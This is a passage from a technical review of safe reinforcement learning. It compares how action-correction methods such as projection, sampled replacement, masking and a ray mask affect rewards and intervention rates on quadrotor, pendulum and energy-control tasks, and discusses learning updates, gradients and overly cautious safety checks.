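No corrected agent violated the specification during or after training. Without correction, the quadrotor agents trained with SAC, TD3 and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent in the final test episodes, and rewards between −0.86 and −0.90. The uncorrected discrete PPO agent, however, had no violations in those episodes and a reward of −0.11, as good as that of any corrected PPO agent.

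The next table gives the average quadrotor reward for four of the variants; values closer to zero are better. For replacement and projection, it also gives the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the method changed the action.

| Algorithm | Sampled replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 / 23% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 / 2% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.25 |
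| TD3 | −0.19 / 12% | −0.25 / 26% | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 / 0% | −0.09 / 12% | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and intervened in 5 per cent of steps, while projection scored −0.20 and intervened in 52 per cent.

Replacement did best on average, but projection did better with continuous PPO and masking did better with TD3. Many of the differences were no larger than the standard deviations, which reached 0.16. On the pendulum, the corrections differed less, and the box mask performed well.

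Projection's high intervention rates may arise because the nearest verified action usually lies on the edge of A(s), and the state after such an action often has few verified actions. A few unsafe proposals in a row can therefore leave the agent very little choice. A random verified action is more likely to take the quadrotor back towards the middle of its invariant set. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point some way inside the edge.

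The balancing task may also favour replacement, because the best place for the quadrotor is well inside the invariant set, where a random safe action seldom does much harm. In a race, the fastest safe action may lie on the edge of the set of safe actions, so replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one could lose far more time than projecting it to the nearest safe action.

Performance also depends on how a method chooses the substitute action. Fail-safe replacement scored better than random replacement with continuous PPO (−0.27) but worse with discrete PPO (−0.34 compared with −0.13). *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier replacement methods, including shields built from linear temporal logic, pick substitutes without regard to performance. Its shield uses predicted trajectories to update the agent's estimates of how good the available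 actions are, so that the agent picks better ones that are also likely to be safe.

The benchmark compared corrections under one specification, so it does not rank specifications. Ranking them would require testing different specifications with the same task, algorithm and correction. The Aachen junction study did part of this by switching its two checks on and off, but both checks used unsafe sets.

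### Which action should the agent learn from?

After each step, the learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When a method has corrected the action, the engineer has to decide whether to store the proposed action, the executed action or both. The engineer can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction.

In the benchmark, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the best rewards and the fewest interventions on average. Averaged over the five variants, it raised the quadrotor reward from −0.24 to −0.21 for projection and from −0.18 to −0.16 for replacement. For projection with discrete PPO, the intervention rate fell from 46 to 2 per cent. However, the penalty made projection slightly worse with continuous PPO and replacement slightly worse with TD3.

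The penalty helps because projection can make different unsafe proposals indistinguishable to the agent. The car executes 2.5 m/s² whether the agent proposes 2.6 or 3, and both proposals earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. From a constant penalty, which Krasowski and colleagues found sufficient in their experiments, the agent can learn that both proposals were unsafe. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the correction, the agent can also learn that 2.6 was closer to the safe action. Either kind changes the reward, so a badly chosen penalty can make the agent avoid corrections even when doing so worsens its performance on the task.

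Storing the executed action seems more natural, because that action produced the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates how good actions are. The benchmark supports this only for some algorithms. TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy, so they can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. With projection, all three got slightly more reward when they learned from the executed action. PPO is on-policy, so it is designed for data from its current policy. With discrete PPO and replacement, storing the executed action lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the intervention rate from 2 to 82 per cent.

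Masking discrete actions avoids this choice because the proposed and executed actions are the same. But the mask must also apply to the learning update. DQN calculates an action's value partly from the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. If the network estimates 50 points for driving into the junction and 20 for waiting, and the safety check rules out driving in, the update has to use 20. Otherwise, the agent would steer towards states for rewards it can never collect.

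### Gradients through the correction

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate from many trials how a change to the action would affect the reward. In a differentiable simulator, a program can instead calculate this effect from the equations of motion. Walter and colleagues combined such analytic gradients with projection and the ray mask. If a is the proposal and ã the executed action, the chain rule gives

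∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂ã)(∂ã/∂a),

where ∂r/∂ã also includes the effect of the action on the next state. The last factor depends on the correction. With projection, ã stays at 2.5 m/s² for every proposal above that, so the factor is zero and the agent receives no signal to change its proposal. With several action variables, projection onto a flat boundary removes only the part of the gradient at right angles to the boundary. The ray mask always leaves a signal, though a weaker one. In the car example, its factor is about 0.88 for proposals above the centre.

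The researchers compared SHAC, which uses analytic gradients, with SAC and PPO, which rely on sampling. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, and to run a household's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the battery charge and room temperature within limits. They used ten seeds per configuration. Each cell gives the average return without correction, with projection and with the ray mask, excluding runs that never converged.

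| Task | SHAC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 / −8 / −8 | −14 / −1,083 / −424 | −596 / −10 / −12 |
| Quadrotor | −157 / −333 / −251 | −1,046 / −338 / −377 | −1,710 / −402 / −379 |
| Household energy | −114,164 / −89,167 / −8,793 | −5,225 / −150,179 / −1,843 | −2,739 / −2,293 / −339,006 |

In the household task, the ray mask gave SAC its best result and PPO by far its worst, although the limits were the same. On the pendulum, both corrections greatly improved PPO's results but severely worsened SAC's. An engineer therefore can't choose a correction from the specification alone. The researchers had tuned the algorithms' settings without any correction, so separate tuning might improve the corrected results.

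With SHAC, two of the ten pendulum runs with projection never converged, while one failed without correction and none failed with the ray mask. Walter and colleagues attribute the increase to the lost gradient, since the pendulum has only one action variable. They then added a term to the training objective that grows with the squared distance between a and ã, which supplies a gradient towards the verified set and works much like the penalty in the benchmark. With this term, projection performed about as well as training without correction, although one pendulum run still failed to converge.

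Another version of the ray mask hardly changes safe proposals and moves unsafe ones near the edge of the safe action set. With the extra term, this version did best among the corrected SHAC agents on the quadrotor, and none of its runs got stuck in any task.

Training with projection took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as training without correction, and the ray mask took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long. Part of this extra time comes from the specification. A limit on the actions themselves, such as a maximum motor torque, gives the verified set directly. With a limit on the states, the program must work out at every step which actions respect it, and the ray mask must also find the centre of the resulting set. Walter and colleagues expect the ray mask to need much less computation when the specification limits the actions.

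### When the check rejects safe actions

A cautious check can change what the agent learns more than the choice of correction does. At 18 m and 10 m/s, the one-step check verifies about 94 per cent of the car's range of accelerations. The barrier condition with α(h) equal to h per second allows accelerations of at most −1 m/s², which is 50 per cent of the range. In such states, an untrained agent that proposes accelerations at random would need correction about 6 per cent of the time with the one-step check and half the time with the barrier condition.

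With projection, half of the agent's experience in this state would then be braking at exactly 1 m/s², while with sampled replacement its experience would range from gentle to full braking. The agent would not find out what happens if it holds its speed in either case. If the task rewards an early arrival, the agent learns to brake as gently as the check allows, although the specification would let it accelerate. More training cannot correct this, because the better actions are never available.

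*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* claims to prove that correction during training need not cause any further loss. In the limit, an agent that learns behind a safety filter, without considering safety itself, can perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. The result concerns the best performance within the constraints, so a cautious filter can still wrongly reject safe actions. It also doesn't establish how long training takes, and the large differences between corrections in the experiments arose after a limited number of steps.

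Temporal rules can limit the agent's choice of actions based on what happened earlier. For example, after each switch of the water tank's valve, the agent has no choice of action for two seconds. A more accurate model would not remove this restriction, because it comes from the rule itself. A finer grid would, however, remove the extra caution caused by the coarse tank model.

A more accurate check takes more computing time at every step. Stolz and colleagues expect an intermediate precision to work best, because a loose limit on the actions barely speeds up learning, while computing a tight one may take longer than the training steps it saves. They consider the extra computation acceptable when the verified set also provides a safety guarantee.
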